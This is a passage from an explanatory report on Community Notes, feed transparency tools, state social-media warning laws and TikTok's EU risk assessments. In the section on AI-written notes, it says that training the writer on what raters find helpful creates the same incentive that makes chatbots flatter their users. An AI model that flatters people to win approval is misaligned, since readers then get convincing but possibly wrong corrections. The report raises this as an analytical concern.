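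Newer data mostly measure approval of notes. X occasionally shows notes to randomly chosen users, who are less likely to have a prior interest in the post than people who saw it in their feeds. Laprevotte found that these users rated published notes "helpful" 91% of the time. This eases concern about bias in who chooses to rate, but randomly chosen users can also be wrong about facts.

The model doesn't check facts, so a false note can pass if both sides share a mistake. Approval from both sides is good evidence of truth only to the extent that raters judge independently. Since September 2022, X has given them a reason to conform, because contributors gain or lose standing according to whether their ratings match the final result. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after this change. The share of raters on the minority side of the axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those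 who remained there moved closer to the centre. Controversial topics also received relatively fewer notes. But Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and the upheaval may have changed who took part and how they rated. Established contributors moved further than newcomers, which supports the conformity explanation but doesn't fully separate the rule's effect from the takeover's.

### Whether readers' beliefs improve

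Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in April 2022 and showed a random group the notes along with the posts. People who saw a note selected by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's misleading claim than people who saw the post alone, and 44% strongly disagreed with it, compared with 29%. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier survey had found a 41% reduction in agreement, but the researchers had used that survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect, so the later figure is more trustworthy.

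The notes made no significant difference when the researchers asked whether the post was "accurate" instead of whether people agreed with its claim. The researchers suspect that some readers accept that a claim is false but still call the post accurate because it speaks to a larger truth. A platform that asked only about accuracy would have missed the notes' effect on agreement.

This was Twitter's study of its own product, and people answered straight after reading. Independent research on fact-checking has found effects in the same direction. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a review of 30 studies in which fact-checks moved political beliefs by an average of 0.29 SD. That is far more than most feed experiments find for any outcome, which is unsurprising because a fact-check addresses the same claim that the survey then asks about. However, notes are not always the best format. *Can Community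 Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which notes reduced belief in positive rumours more than links to related articles did, but the links worked better for negative rumours.

### Effects on sharing, and why timing matters so much

In a randomised test during normal use of Twitter, Wojcik and colleagues found that people who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet it. Miller and colleagues cite two later, larger estimates for public notes. Isaac Slaughter and co-authors found that reposts fell by 46% once a note appeared, and Yuwei Chuai and co-authors estimated that notes reduced the spread of posts by 62%.

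These percentages apply only to what happens after the note appears. According to Laprevotte, notes have historically become visible after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened. Suppose a false post would get 10,000 reposts without a note. A note that arrives after 8,000 of them and cuts the rest by 46% prevents 920 reposts, about 9% of the total. The same note arriving after 2,000 reposts would prevent 3,680. Early notes also seem to work better for each remaining reader. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite a reduction in reposts of about 50% for notes that appear within 12 hours, and less than 10% for notes that appear after about 48 hours.

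Timing also helps to explain two findings that seem to contradict each other. Borenstein and colleagues point out that Chuai's team first reported a large reduction in spread and then, in a separate analysis of the programme's roll-out, found no effect on engagement with misinformation. A note can strongly affect the post it is attached to, but the programme may hardly change total engagement with misinformation if notes reach few posts and arrive late.

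Chuai and co-authors found that a note roughly doubled the odds that a post's author would delete it. But *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) reports no detectable improvement in what authors post afterwards.

### How many misleading posts never get a note

X published 91,670 of the 857,256 notes that contributors proposed between November 2025 and August 2026, or about 11%. Laprevotte reports an average delay of 26 hours between a post and its note. That is a long time for a viral rumour, though the median professional fact-check during the 2022 US midterm elections came four days after the false story first appeared.

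Counting notes understates the gap because many false posts never have a note proposed. For the 2026 midterms, the rating service NewsGuard started from false claims instead of notes. It found no note on 93.1% of them, and only 13 corrected posts, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

Elections are a hard case for bridging. In the example above, note B could be true and still fail because four people on the other side disliked it. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledged this risk in 2022 and warned that, in an extreme case, the system might select good notes only on trivial topics, though they had seen good ones on politics and health. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes how part of the American right has come to take it on faith that elections are rigged. On such a subject, there may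 be no correction that people on both sides find helpful. Lowering the threshold would let through more true notes, but also more that are merely partisan.

Raters could also block a note deliberately. Requiring broad agreement protects well against publishing bad notes, but it lets a few hostile raters stop good ones. Laprevotte cites simulations by Bao Tran Truong and co-authors in which a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes it targeted. Suppression seems to be easier than promotion. In Laprevotte's offline tests, a single established account could suppress 24% of the notes it targeted under X's current rules, while five accounts together could get only 4% of their targets published.

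Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, blame part of the delay and the weakness to manipulation on the model's equal treatment of raters. They multiply the note intercept by a number for each rater, ρ_u, which measures how closely that person's ratings follow the quality of notes once viewpoint is set aside:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + (ρ_u × i_n) + (f_u × f_n)

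Someone who rates at random gets a ρ_u near zero and hardly affects the result. On data from before the 2024 election, this model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the existing one. "Accuracy" here means closeness to the score a note would eventually get from all its raters, so someone who correctly spots an error that everyone else misses would still lose influence.

Laprevotte proposes a different change, which is to publish a note if the evidence from its raters is at least as strong as that behind five notes X has already published. Applied to X's records, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. Randomly chosen users rated the added notes somewhat less helpful than X's own selection (86% against 91%). The rule also made coordinated promotion easier, as five accounts could get 18% of the notes they targeted published.

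### What a successful note costs the platform

A note that persuades people to stop sharing a post also reduces the activity that X's ranking uses to raise a post's score, so the score probably falls and the feed shows the post to fewer people. This improves accuracy but reduces engagement with the post, and faster notes increase both effects. In the example with 10,000 reposts, showing the note earlier raises the number of reposts it prevents from 920 to 3,680.

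A company that judged Community Notes by engagement, as Facebook judged its ranking changes by MSI, would therefore prefer late notes to early ones. Yet X has spent money on making them faster. One reason may be that notes reduce total engagement only modestly. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, posts that drew even one sign of doubt from a user, such as asking X's chatbot Grok whether they were true, accounted for about 8% of views, and most of those posts never get a note. The conflict between engagement and early notes would grow if more posts got notes. It is greatest for false posts with millions of views, because an early note there does the most good and loses the most engagement.

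### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let AI systems propose notes, which human contributors then rate in the usual way. The largest of these systems is X's own, the Community Writer. It selects posts that users have questioned, predicts which of them could get a published note, and uses two versions of Grok to research and draft the note. Other models reject weak drafts. After a note is submitted, another model monitors its ratings and can delete it if it looks unpromising, after as few as three ratings.

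Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, report that the Community Writer produced 52% of published notes in June 2026 while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. The number of notes X publishes each day rose 86% in the year after AI writers were introduced. On 42% of the posts that had a published note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, but it could also be that no human writer would have got to those posts.

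In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, outside researchers Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes from their own AI writer with 1,332 human notes. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the AI notes were about as successful as the human ones. X published about 28% of the AI notes and 27% of the human notes in this group, and raters rejected fewer of the AI notes. The AI notes did worse when the minimum was lowered to ten ratings. They also received fewer ratings overall, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes.

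Raters' attention is now the scarce resource. More than half the notes stuck at "Needs More Ratings" have fewer than ten ratings, and in practice a note needs about ten to be published. A machine can also write drafts much faster than volunteers can read them. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) warns that raters' reluctance to make an effort could undermine the programme. A rater who doesn't open the source can judge only whether a note sounds right, and X trains its AI writer on what people have found helpful. The same incentive makes chatbots flatter their users, although this writer has to satisfy both sides. But one of the models that reject notes compares those on images and videos with screenshots of their sources, which should catch some convincing errors.

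The programme's founding principle is that users, not the company or an AI, decide which notes appear. Raters still make that decision, but DiResta points out that X runs the six AI accounts that dominate note-writing. The company's models therefore strongly influence which posts get a draft. X has released the Community Writer's code, so outsiders can at least examine how it chooses.

### Adoption by other platforms

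YouTube and TikTok have tried similar systems. Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States, and its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, describes notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads as an alternative to relying on outside fact-checkers. Laprevotte, citing a March 2026 assessment by Meta's Oversight Board, reports that Meta publishes only 6% of proposed notes and that the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries. Meta's algorithm is also closed, so outsiders cannot replay its decisions as Laprevotte did with X's.

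Replacing fact-checkers with notes may weaken the notes. Miller and colleagues cite a finding by Borenstein's team that notes on previously documented misinformation are twice as likely as other notes to cite fact-checking sources. If platforms stop paying fact-checking organisations, contributors will have fewer investigations to link to.

### Correcting a post and disclosing what the feed has done

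Readers can learn from a note what is wrong with a post, but most people who engaged with the post did so before the note appeared. As a partial remedy, X plans to notify people when a post they liked, replied to or reposted gets a note, Mehrotra (2026) reports in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted*. Hutchinson (2026), in *X will DM users about Community Notes updates*, says this appears to duplicate something X already does. Such alerts can reach people who reacted to a rumour and believed it before the note appeared, but not the larger number who read it without reacting.

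Even if every reader were alerted promptly, the alert would cover only one claim. Readers would not learn from it that the feed had shown them a dozen false posts about the same subject, or that they had started following the author after seeing the post in "For you". The alert would also miss distortions that involve no false posts, such as those created by a feed full of true burglary reports, where contributors would have nothing to correct.

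X already needs to keep records of which posts it showed each user and which posts later received notes. It could come closer to disclosing the feed's effects by combining these records, for example in a monthly summary of how many noted posts a user had seen, on what subjects, and how many came from accounts the user did not follow. The summary would measure exposure, not changes in belief. It would also make the feed look more accurate than it is, because most of the false election claims that NewsGuard examined had no note and would not be counted.

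## Labels, explanations and controls shown to users

Meta's Instagram already gives each user a personal summary of this kind, called "Your Algorithm", though it lists subjects and leaves out whether the posts were accurate. Instagram launched it in December 2025 for Reels, its short videos, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June.

### What "Your Algorithm" shows

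Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a feature that lets users see and change the topics used to recommend posts to them. Users tap an icon to see an AI-written summary of the interests Instagram has inferred for them. They can ask for more or less of a topic or type in a new one, and the change applies to Reels, Explore and the main feed. When the system recommends a post because of one of these topics, the post carries a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to see related posts or change their settings. They can also share their list of interests with followers.

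If a user's list reads "running, street style, true crime", they can't tell from it whether true crime makes up 3% of their feed or 30%. That proportion matters if the posts are distorting their idea of how common murder is. Instagram's announcement mentions no such figure, and no way to find out which of the user's actions put true crime on the list or how much a topic counts compared with predicted likes and comments.

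Topic is also a weak indicator of quality. "Vaccines" covers both a paediatrician's advice and a rumour, so a user who asks for more posts about vaccines could end up better or worse informed.

Unlike the topic list, Instagram's older reset button lets users start their recommendations afresh. When the company was testing it, Fortune (2024) reported that it would also let users review the accounts they follow and drop some of them. This review is useful because people who turned the algorithm off in the 2023 experiment on X kept following much the same accounts. The reset does not delete the user's data from the app.

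TikTok's "Manage Topics" tool has users choose from generic categories such as travel or current affairs, whereas Instagram bases its list of topics on each person's recent activity, Search Engine Land reports. *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes most existing controls as coarse. YouTube users can clear their watch history or set how long the company keeps it, and TikTok users can switch broad personalisation settings on or off. TikTok also explains why a particular video appeared, but it gives only general categories and does not show how much each one counted.

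### Four things a notice can reveal

These features answer different questions, and a platform can be open about one while staying silent about the others.

| What the notice reveals | Invented example | What Instagram's tool offers |
|---|---|---|
| Why an item appeared | "You watched two videos about marathons." | A topic label on some posts |
| What the system has inferred | "You are interested in running." | An AI-written list of topics |
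| How the user's exposure differs from other people's | "25% of your posts are about crime. For a typical user it is 5%." | Nothing |
| What the feed has done to the user's beliefs | "After two months on this feed, people overestimated burglary by more than people on a chronological feed did." | Nothing |

None of the Instagram, TikTok or YouTube features described above shows users how the feed has affected their beliefs. A smaller service might do so, but it would need evidence that usage records don't contain. A platform can compare users' exposure just by counting posts, but to measure how a feed changes beliefs, it has to give different feeds to random groups and ask them questions with known answers. Large platforms already test features on random groups all the time, so they would mainly need to add these questions.

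Exposure figures are easier to produce, but users need a sensible baseline to compare them with. If the typical feed also exaggerates crime, a user whose feed matches it will wrongly conclude that theirs is balanced. For burglary, a platform could show the number of reports in the feed next to the number of burglaries the police recorded, but most subjects have no such count.

### How an explanation can mislead people about themselves

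*Recommended Selves*, by the philosopher Étienne Brown, argues that people naturally wonder why they see particular content, and invent an explanation if nobody gives them one. In its hypothetical example, Farah, a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, sees her feed fill with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. The system chose them mainly because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents. Not knowing this, she concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim woman, and responds by seeing less of her conservative relatives. She has acted on a false belief about herself, although none of the posts she saw needed to be false.

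The same guesswork can turn out well. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The recommendations led her to question her sexuality, but she found the answer for herself, and Brown thinks this is a legitimate way to learn who one is. It works better, though, for people who know what the recommendation was based on. Brown therefore considers an explanation like "users like you engaged with similar content" worthless unless users are also told what "like you" means, since it could refer to people who behave the same way or people who live nearby.

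By this standard, a list of interests might make Farah's mistake worse. If the system recommends religious posts to her because of her address, and a summary then lists religion among her interests, the summary appears to confirm what she wrongly suspected. She can ask for less of the topic, but she still won't know why the system recommended it.

Wu and colleagues designed a mock-up of TikTok that would help Farah. It puts a coloured icon on each video to show which kind of data contributed most to the recommendation, with an approximate percentage. Farah would see a blue icon, which stands for demographics, including location. Green stands for the user's own clicks, likes and viewing time. Users can also move sliders to change how much each kind of data counts, or tell the system to rely more on recent behaviour. A "Data Diary" shows how their searches, follows and skipped videos have changed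 their recommendations over about the past three months.

Displaying each cause's percentage share of a recommendation is easier than calculating it. Suppose the system shows Farah a video only because she lives in Whitechapel and once watched a similar clip, and would not have shown it if either had been missing. Both causes were necessary, so calling each of them "50%" is a convention. Brown notes that as recommendation models become more complex, it gets harder to explain their recommendations in a way ordinary users can follow.

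### Whether people use controls, and whether controls work

The 19 people who tried the mock-up said in interviews that it helped them understand how their actions affected recommendations. This is useful for a designer but weak evidence for dashboards, because the mock-up did not rank anyone's real feed and nobody measured whether participants' beliefs about themselves or the world became more accurate.

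Instagram says that recommendations "will adapt" when users change their topics, but its announcement gives no figures for how far or how fast. A simple test would be to ask a random half of volunteers to request less true crime, and count the true-crime posts in everyone's feeds before and for several weeks afterwards. The long follow-up matters because the system keeps learning from behaviour, and someone who asks for less true crime but still watches murder videos to the end gives it conflicting signals.

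Many people also ignore controls. Brown cites a review in which Jonathan Stray and co-authors conclude that many users don't see the value in them. But that may be due more to the controls than to the users. Brown also describes an experiment by Hunt Allcott and co-authors in which participants could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People seem willing to use a control if it clearly does what they want, though limiting time is a much simpler request than describing a good feed.

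Giving users more control does not necessarily make their beliefs more accurate. People who ask for more of what they already agree with may get a filtered sample, as in the three-post case, and people who ask for less politics may know less about it. Brown also worries that control could limit self-knowledge. If Spotify had suggested only the music that House asked for, she would never have seen the playlist that started her thinking. As a remedy, Brown proposes that the system describe the pattern it has detected and let the user choose whether to get more of it.

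### Recommendations as evidence

People may also treat the recommendation itself as information about the item. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films but does not stream them. For each of 1,006 users, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings for that user and split them at random into three groups of equal predicted quality. Films from the first group could appear among the site's "top picks". Films from the second group never appeared there, but the researchers showed users their posters in a survey and asked what ratings they expected to give. Films from the third group appeared in neither place.

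| Group of films | Chance that a user watched a given film within six months |
|---|---|
| Neither recommended nor in the survey | 1.2% |
| In the survey only | 1.4% |
| Available for recommendation | 3.0% |

Seeing a film in the survey had a small effect, so drawing attention to a film explains little of the difference. When users were unsure how good a film would be, recommending it made them more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. They also opened the film's details page more often, which moved their beliefs further, but their beliefs shifted even after the researchers controlled for those visits. A recommendation could do little to change users' beliefs when they were already confident.

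Relying on recommendations for unfamiliar films is mostly a good thing on MovieLens, because the site has no films to sell and bases its predictions on a long record of each user's ratings. It also displays the predicted rating, so users may have responded to that number rather than to the film's place among the top picks. A post's position in a news feed is much weaker evidence that the post is true than a MovieLens recommendation is that a user will like a film. The MovieLens result suggests that readers would rely on a post's position most when the subject is unfamiliar, but the effect may not be as large for news as for films.

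Ma, Huang and Dennis (2024) found that labelling articles as recommended by AI lowered readers' belief in true articles and made no material difference to their belief in fake ones. Their paper, *Unintended Consequences of Disclosing Recommendations by Artificial Intelligence versus Humans*, reports two randomised experiments on such labels, which policymakers in many countries were considering making compulsory. When the label named an expert as the recommender, people believed true articles more, and their belief in fake ones again stayed the same. A friend's recommendation had no effect on belief in fake articles and inconsistent effects on belief in true ones.

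Suppose someone reads 50 true and 50 false articles and believes 30 of the true ones and 15 of the false ones. Their epistemic reliability, the share of believed articles that are true, is two-thirds. If an "AI recommended" label reduces the 30 to 25 and leaves the 15 unchanged, the reader becomes more sceptical but less reliable, because the share falls to 62.5%. If an expert's recommendation instead raises the 30 to 35, the share rises to 70%.

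Participants were more likely to like, comment on and share articles they believed, but the AI label also weakened this link. When articles carried the label, reactions depended mainly on whether the article confirmed participants' existing views. A ranking system trained on those reactions would have even less information about which articles readers believed.

Ma and colleagues found that trust in the recommender explained only part of these effects, so it is not clear why the label backfired. The label may also work differently on a real feed, where software selects nearly everything and users would soon stop noticing a label on every post. Instagram's "From Running" label names a topic and does not mention AI, so it could affect belief differently or not at all. A safer, narrower conclusion is that telling people how a story reached them does not help them judge whether it is true. Notes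 attached to posts do better because they address the claim itself.

### What survives a test of retention

A platform that wanted to improve its notices would probably test several versions and keep the best. The trouble is how it would define "best". If it judges notices as it judges other features, by whether people keep coming back, it will tend to discard the ones that work. Roughly,

loss of use = share of users who heed the notice × how much they cut their use

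Suppose users who heed a notice spend 10% less time on the platform, and the company rejects any feature that reduces total use by more than 0.5%. The notice can pass only if no more than 5% of users heed it. A clearer version heeded by 30% of users would cut total use by 3% and be rejected, although it informed six times as many people. After several rounds of testing, the company would be left with notices that few users heed, and could still truthfully say that it had tested them all thoroughly.

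Some good notices would pass a retention test, because people might read them, judge posts more carefully and use the app just as much. Others might stay longer because they trust a platform that is open with them. Topic controls are likely to pass too, since someone who asks for more posts about running will probably enjoy them. A retention test therefore favours telling users what they like over telling them how the feed may be misleading them, even if nobody at the company intends this.

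This argument is about incentives, and outsiders rarely see the tests that could confirm it. A related allegation appears in *Brief in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026), where Minnesota's lawyers cite a Reuters report that Meta stopped a 2019 study after it found that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. That study measured well-being, but a company could just as easily abandon one about beliefs.

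Platforms could judge notices by what people learn from them. A platform could show each version to a random group, ask everyone what the feed tends to distort and some factual questions on that subject, and keep the version whose readers answered most accurately. Staff responsible for growth should not be able to veto that choice. Alternatively, governments could write the notices instead of platforms, as several American states have tried to do.

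### Warnings written by states

In 2024 Vivek Murthy, then US Surgeon General, called for warning labels on social media. Minnesota passed the first state law requiring them in 2025. MPR News' *Pop-up warnings on social media?* (2026) gives the wording that the state's health department approved. The warning says that Minnesota requires the message and that some "studies have shown that too much social media use is linked to" symptoms such as anxiety and depression, and to harm to diet, sleep and body image. It ends with a crisis line number. The law requires the warning every time users sign in, and they must acknowledge it before they can get to any posts.

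The Minnesota law took effect on 1 July 2026, but no warnings appeared that morning on the sites MPR News checked. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Snap, had sued. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law immediately so the court could first rule on a motion to dismiss.

Colorado's law applies only to users under 18. They would see a warning about mental health after spending more than an hour on a platform within a day, or when online between 10 pm and 6 am, according to *NetChoice v. Weiser*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Federal judge William Martínez blocked the law in November 2025, before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). Colorado appealed, and 18 attorneys general backed the state in May 2026, according to the California Attorney General's Office's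 *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026). WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), a notice from a legal group that opposed the law, reports that Colorado has since dropped the appeal. The notice gives the date as 2 December 2026, which still needs confirmation.

California and New York have passed similar laws. California's applies to teenagers. In 2025, The New York Sun's *‘Big Tech’ Sues To Stop Colorado Law* described the California bill as requiring a warning when a user first opened a platform and another after three hours of use. Bilyk (2026), in *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*, reported a lawsuit against the law in late October. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November over what Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls "state-scripted" warnings. The New York requirement had not yet taken effect then, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social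 Media Warning Law*.

All four of these laws are about health, mainly mental health, not the accuracy of users' beliefs. Another Minnesota law comes a little closer, because it requires platforms to disclose how their algorithms assess content. NetChoice sued over that law as well, and MediaPost reported in late 2025 that the state had delayed enforcing it. Like the EU's disclosure duties, the law covers how the feed works, not how the feed affects users' beliefs.

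### The dispute over compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. American courts are more lenient about required disclosures in advertising and trade. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 *Zauderer* decision, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonably related to a government interest and not unduly burdensome. Outside commerce, a law that dictates what someone says usually faces strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. The state must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

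Minnesota argues in its brief that signing in is a commercial transaction in which users get access and the platform gets to show them advertisements and use their data. On this view, the warning resembles the calorie counts on a restaurant menu, or the safety pamphlets that a Maryland county makes gun shops hand out. NetChoice replies that the health effects are the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate" (complaint, quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law*, 2026).

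In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado ruled in favour of NetChoice, describing the required disclosures as non-commercial and the platforms as probably engaged in expressive speech. The law professor Eric Goldman explains in *Colorado’s Mandatory Social Media “Warning Labels” Are Unconstitutional* (2025) that the court refused to apply the lenient test and that the law failed strict scrutiny. The ruling is preliminary and does not bind the judge in Minnesota.

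Minnesota's warning is worded cautiously enough to be literally true, since some studies have found such links, but it is selective. The Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which Minnesota cites, described broad scientific agreement that social media can both benefit and harm young people. The warning mentions only the harm, so a reader who sees it every day gets a biased sample of the evidence. Adding the benefits would make the warning more accurate, but also longer and probably less effective at discouraging overuse.

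Users may also stop noticing a warning they see constantly. NetChoice predicted this "warning fatigue" in testimony against the New York bill. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but the prediction is plausible. If it is right, users could ignore even a warning whose wording the state wrote.

A state would have a weaker case for warning people that feeds cause false beliefs than these states have for their health warnings. Most field experiments found no measurable change in accuracy, and removing reshared posts from Facebook left people knowing less about the news. A general warning that feeds misinform people would therefore be hard to defend as "purely factual and uncontroversial". A notice that described one experiment's participants, comparison and result would be easier to defend, because it would include only what the researchers observed. A platform could still object that the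 state had chosen an experiment that supported its position.

If a federal ruling in California prevails, states may find it easier to regulate how a feed selects posts than to make platforms tell users how that selection affects them. PPC Land (2026) reports that in August the judge, Edward Davila, refused to block parts of a law on minors' feeds. He held that the ranking systems behind personalised feeds carry no expressive message of their own, so the First Amendment does not protect them. The Colorado court took a different view of what platforms do, and higher courts may have to settle the disagreement.

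## TikTok's published risk ratings and the European Commission's findings

The European Union requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their own services every year, reduce those risks and publish a report. It does not write warnings for them to display. TikTok has rated the risks of its feed under these rules, and the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has preliminarily found both TikTok's assessment of the risks and its steps to reduce them inadequate.

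### What the law requires of recommenders

The duties come from the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Five articles matter most for feeds:

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| 27 | State the main parameters of its recommender in plain language in its terms and conditions, with any options for changing them |
| 34 | Assess systemic risks from its design and algorithms at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks |
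| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks |
| 38 | Offer at least one option for each recommender that does not rely on profiling |
| 42 | Publish reports on the risks, the measures and an outside audit |

Article 27 applies to most online platforms, while the other four articles apply only to the very large ones. *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains that platforms must give the relative importance of the parameters, such as watch history or location, but need not list every parameter. Article 42 also lets a platform leave confidential information out of the public report, as long as it sends regulators the full version.

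Article 34 requires every assessment to cover four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections or public security; and risks involving public health, minors, gender-based violence or serious harm to physical or mental well-being. The wording, as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 34*, covers any "actual or foreseeable negative effects" in most of these areas.

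The list does not mention the accuracy of users' beliefs, but several of the risks could cover it. A feed that misled people about when to vote would harm elections, and one that misled them about vaccines would harm public health. A feed that hid most of the evidence on a subject might count as a risk to fundamental rights, which include freedom of information, though the platform could reply that users are free to search. A feed that made people overestimate how common burglary is would probably have to count as a harm to civic discourse. Users' false beliefs about themselves do not obviously fit any of the listed risks.

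The University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) also points to Recital 67, which warns against practices that distort people's ability to make "free and informed decisions". This comes closer to epistemic reliability, but a recital only helps courts interpret a law, and this one is mainly about manipulative interfaces, such as buttons that steer people towards one choice.

Platforms therefore have a lot of freedom to decide what to assess. The law firm Slaughter and May argues that one would expect the law or official guidance to spell out the risks clearly, so that companies could assess them accurately. *From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, compares the first and second rounds of reports and finds no substantive progress in how platforms think about risks to civic discourse and elections.

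### How TikTok rated its feed

TikTok's 2025 report puts misinformation and civic integrity in one category and youth safety and online engagement in another, according to *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compares such reports with documents from American lawsuits. The Commission's dispute with TikTok is about engagement.

TikTok's term for the relevant problem is "Concentrated Content". As Isola (2026) describes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see. It also acknowledges that watching similar videos repeatedly may harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. TikTok includes this in a group called "Online Engagement Risks", which it rates as follows:

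| | TikTok's rating |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Inherent risk, before mitigation | Medium-High |
| Residual risk, after mitigation | Medium |

These ratings cover the whole group of risks, which includes Concentrated Content, spending too long on the app, comparing oneself with others and copying dangerous challenges. They also cover minors and adults together, although TikTok describes the risks to each separately. The group could therefore be rated "Medium" even if one kind of video poses a high risk to teenagers.

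The ratings also don't show how much the safeguards reduced the risk. Suppose 10% of teenagers would see a harmful run of videos without safeguards, and TikTok counted anything from 2% to 9% as "Medium". The residual rating would be "Medium" whether the safeguards cut the figure to 9% or to 2%.

ECNL (2026), a civil-society group, notes that TikTok also rates the residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium in Year 3" without giving any substantive information on how it reached that rating.

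### Dispersion, and evidence about something else

TikTok's main safeguard against Concentrated Content is "dispersion", in which models avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. Chapman and Steinberg's examples include borderline extreme dieting and fitness, and stories about mental health. The videos do not break TikTok's rules, so the company leaves them on the platform and tries to spread them out.

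How much dispersion protects users depends on its settings. Suppose a teenager watches 60 videos in an evening, and without dispersion 24 of them would be about dieting. Dispersion could mean only that two dieting videos may not appear in a row, in which case the teenager can still see all 24. It could also mean that only one video in ten may be about dieting, which would reduce the number to six. According to Isola, TikTok does not state how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

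TikTok supports the "Medium" rating partly with the number of videos it removed. From the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, it removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges, all after user reports. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that TikTok does not remove, so these figures can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The figures are also hard to interpret as evidence about removal, because a rise could mean that TikTok had become better at finding bad videos or that people had uploaded more of them.

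TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 users in the EU were filtering hashtags or keywords as of March 2025. Chapman and Steinberg ask whether this means the tool is working. The figure shows how many people used a filter, but not how many unwanted videos they still saw. A person who blocks one dieting hashtag may still see the same kind of video under another.

A better measure would cover what happens after someone watches a first video on a sensitive theme, including how many similar videos come next, whether they become more extreme and whether the person stays longer as a result. Isola reports that TikTok gives limited information on these points. The company may have measured them and left the results out of the public version.

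### What TikTok measured internally

Internal documents from lawsuits in the United States, which Chapman and Steinberg compare with the European report, show that companies measure the effects of their safeguards. According to one document, a senior TikTok executive was willing to "accept a 5% drop in stay time" from screen-time tools among groups such as minors and excessive users, and product teams tracked the tools to make sure the drop was no larger.

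The limit works like the retention test imagined earlier for user notices. A 5% limit means very little change for TikTok's heaviest young users. According to one document, the top tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spend more than 242 minutes a day on the app. Cutting 242 minutes by 5% leaves 230. In a test, TikTok measured a similar reduction of about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

The documents also contain figures for how many people use each tool:

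| Tool | Share of users, January 2024 to January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reminder of the daily time limit | 77–91% |
| Screen-time breaks | about 1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | 0.7–1.8% |

TikTok had made the daily limit a default in 2023, which explains most of the difference. But even a tool that people have switched on may have little effect. In an undated internal study, 91% of users watched less than five seconds of the video that suggests taking a break.

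Plaintiffs' experts selected most of this evidence. TikTok and the other defendants have not yet had a full chance to answer it, some of the documents predate newer safety features, and many of the figures cover only American users. The figures show that TikTok could have reported results as well as listing tools, but they don't prove that "Medium" was the wrong rating in Europe in 2025. Chapman and Steinberg add that the lawsuits have so far revealed little about the recommender, so there are no comparable figures for dispersion.

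### The Commission's preliminary findings

The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024. It has since divided the case into several parts, two of which concern the feed's design.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published preliminary findings on what it calls TikTok's addictive design, meaning infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) concludes that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users' physical and mental well-being. According to the Commission, TikTok also disregarded important signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

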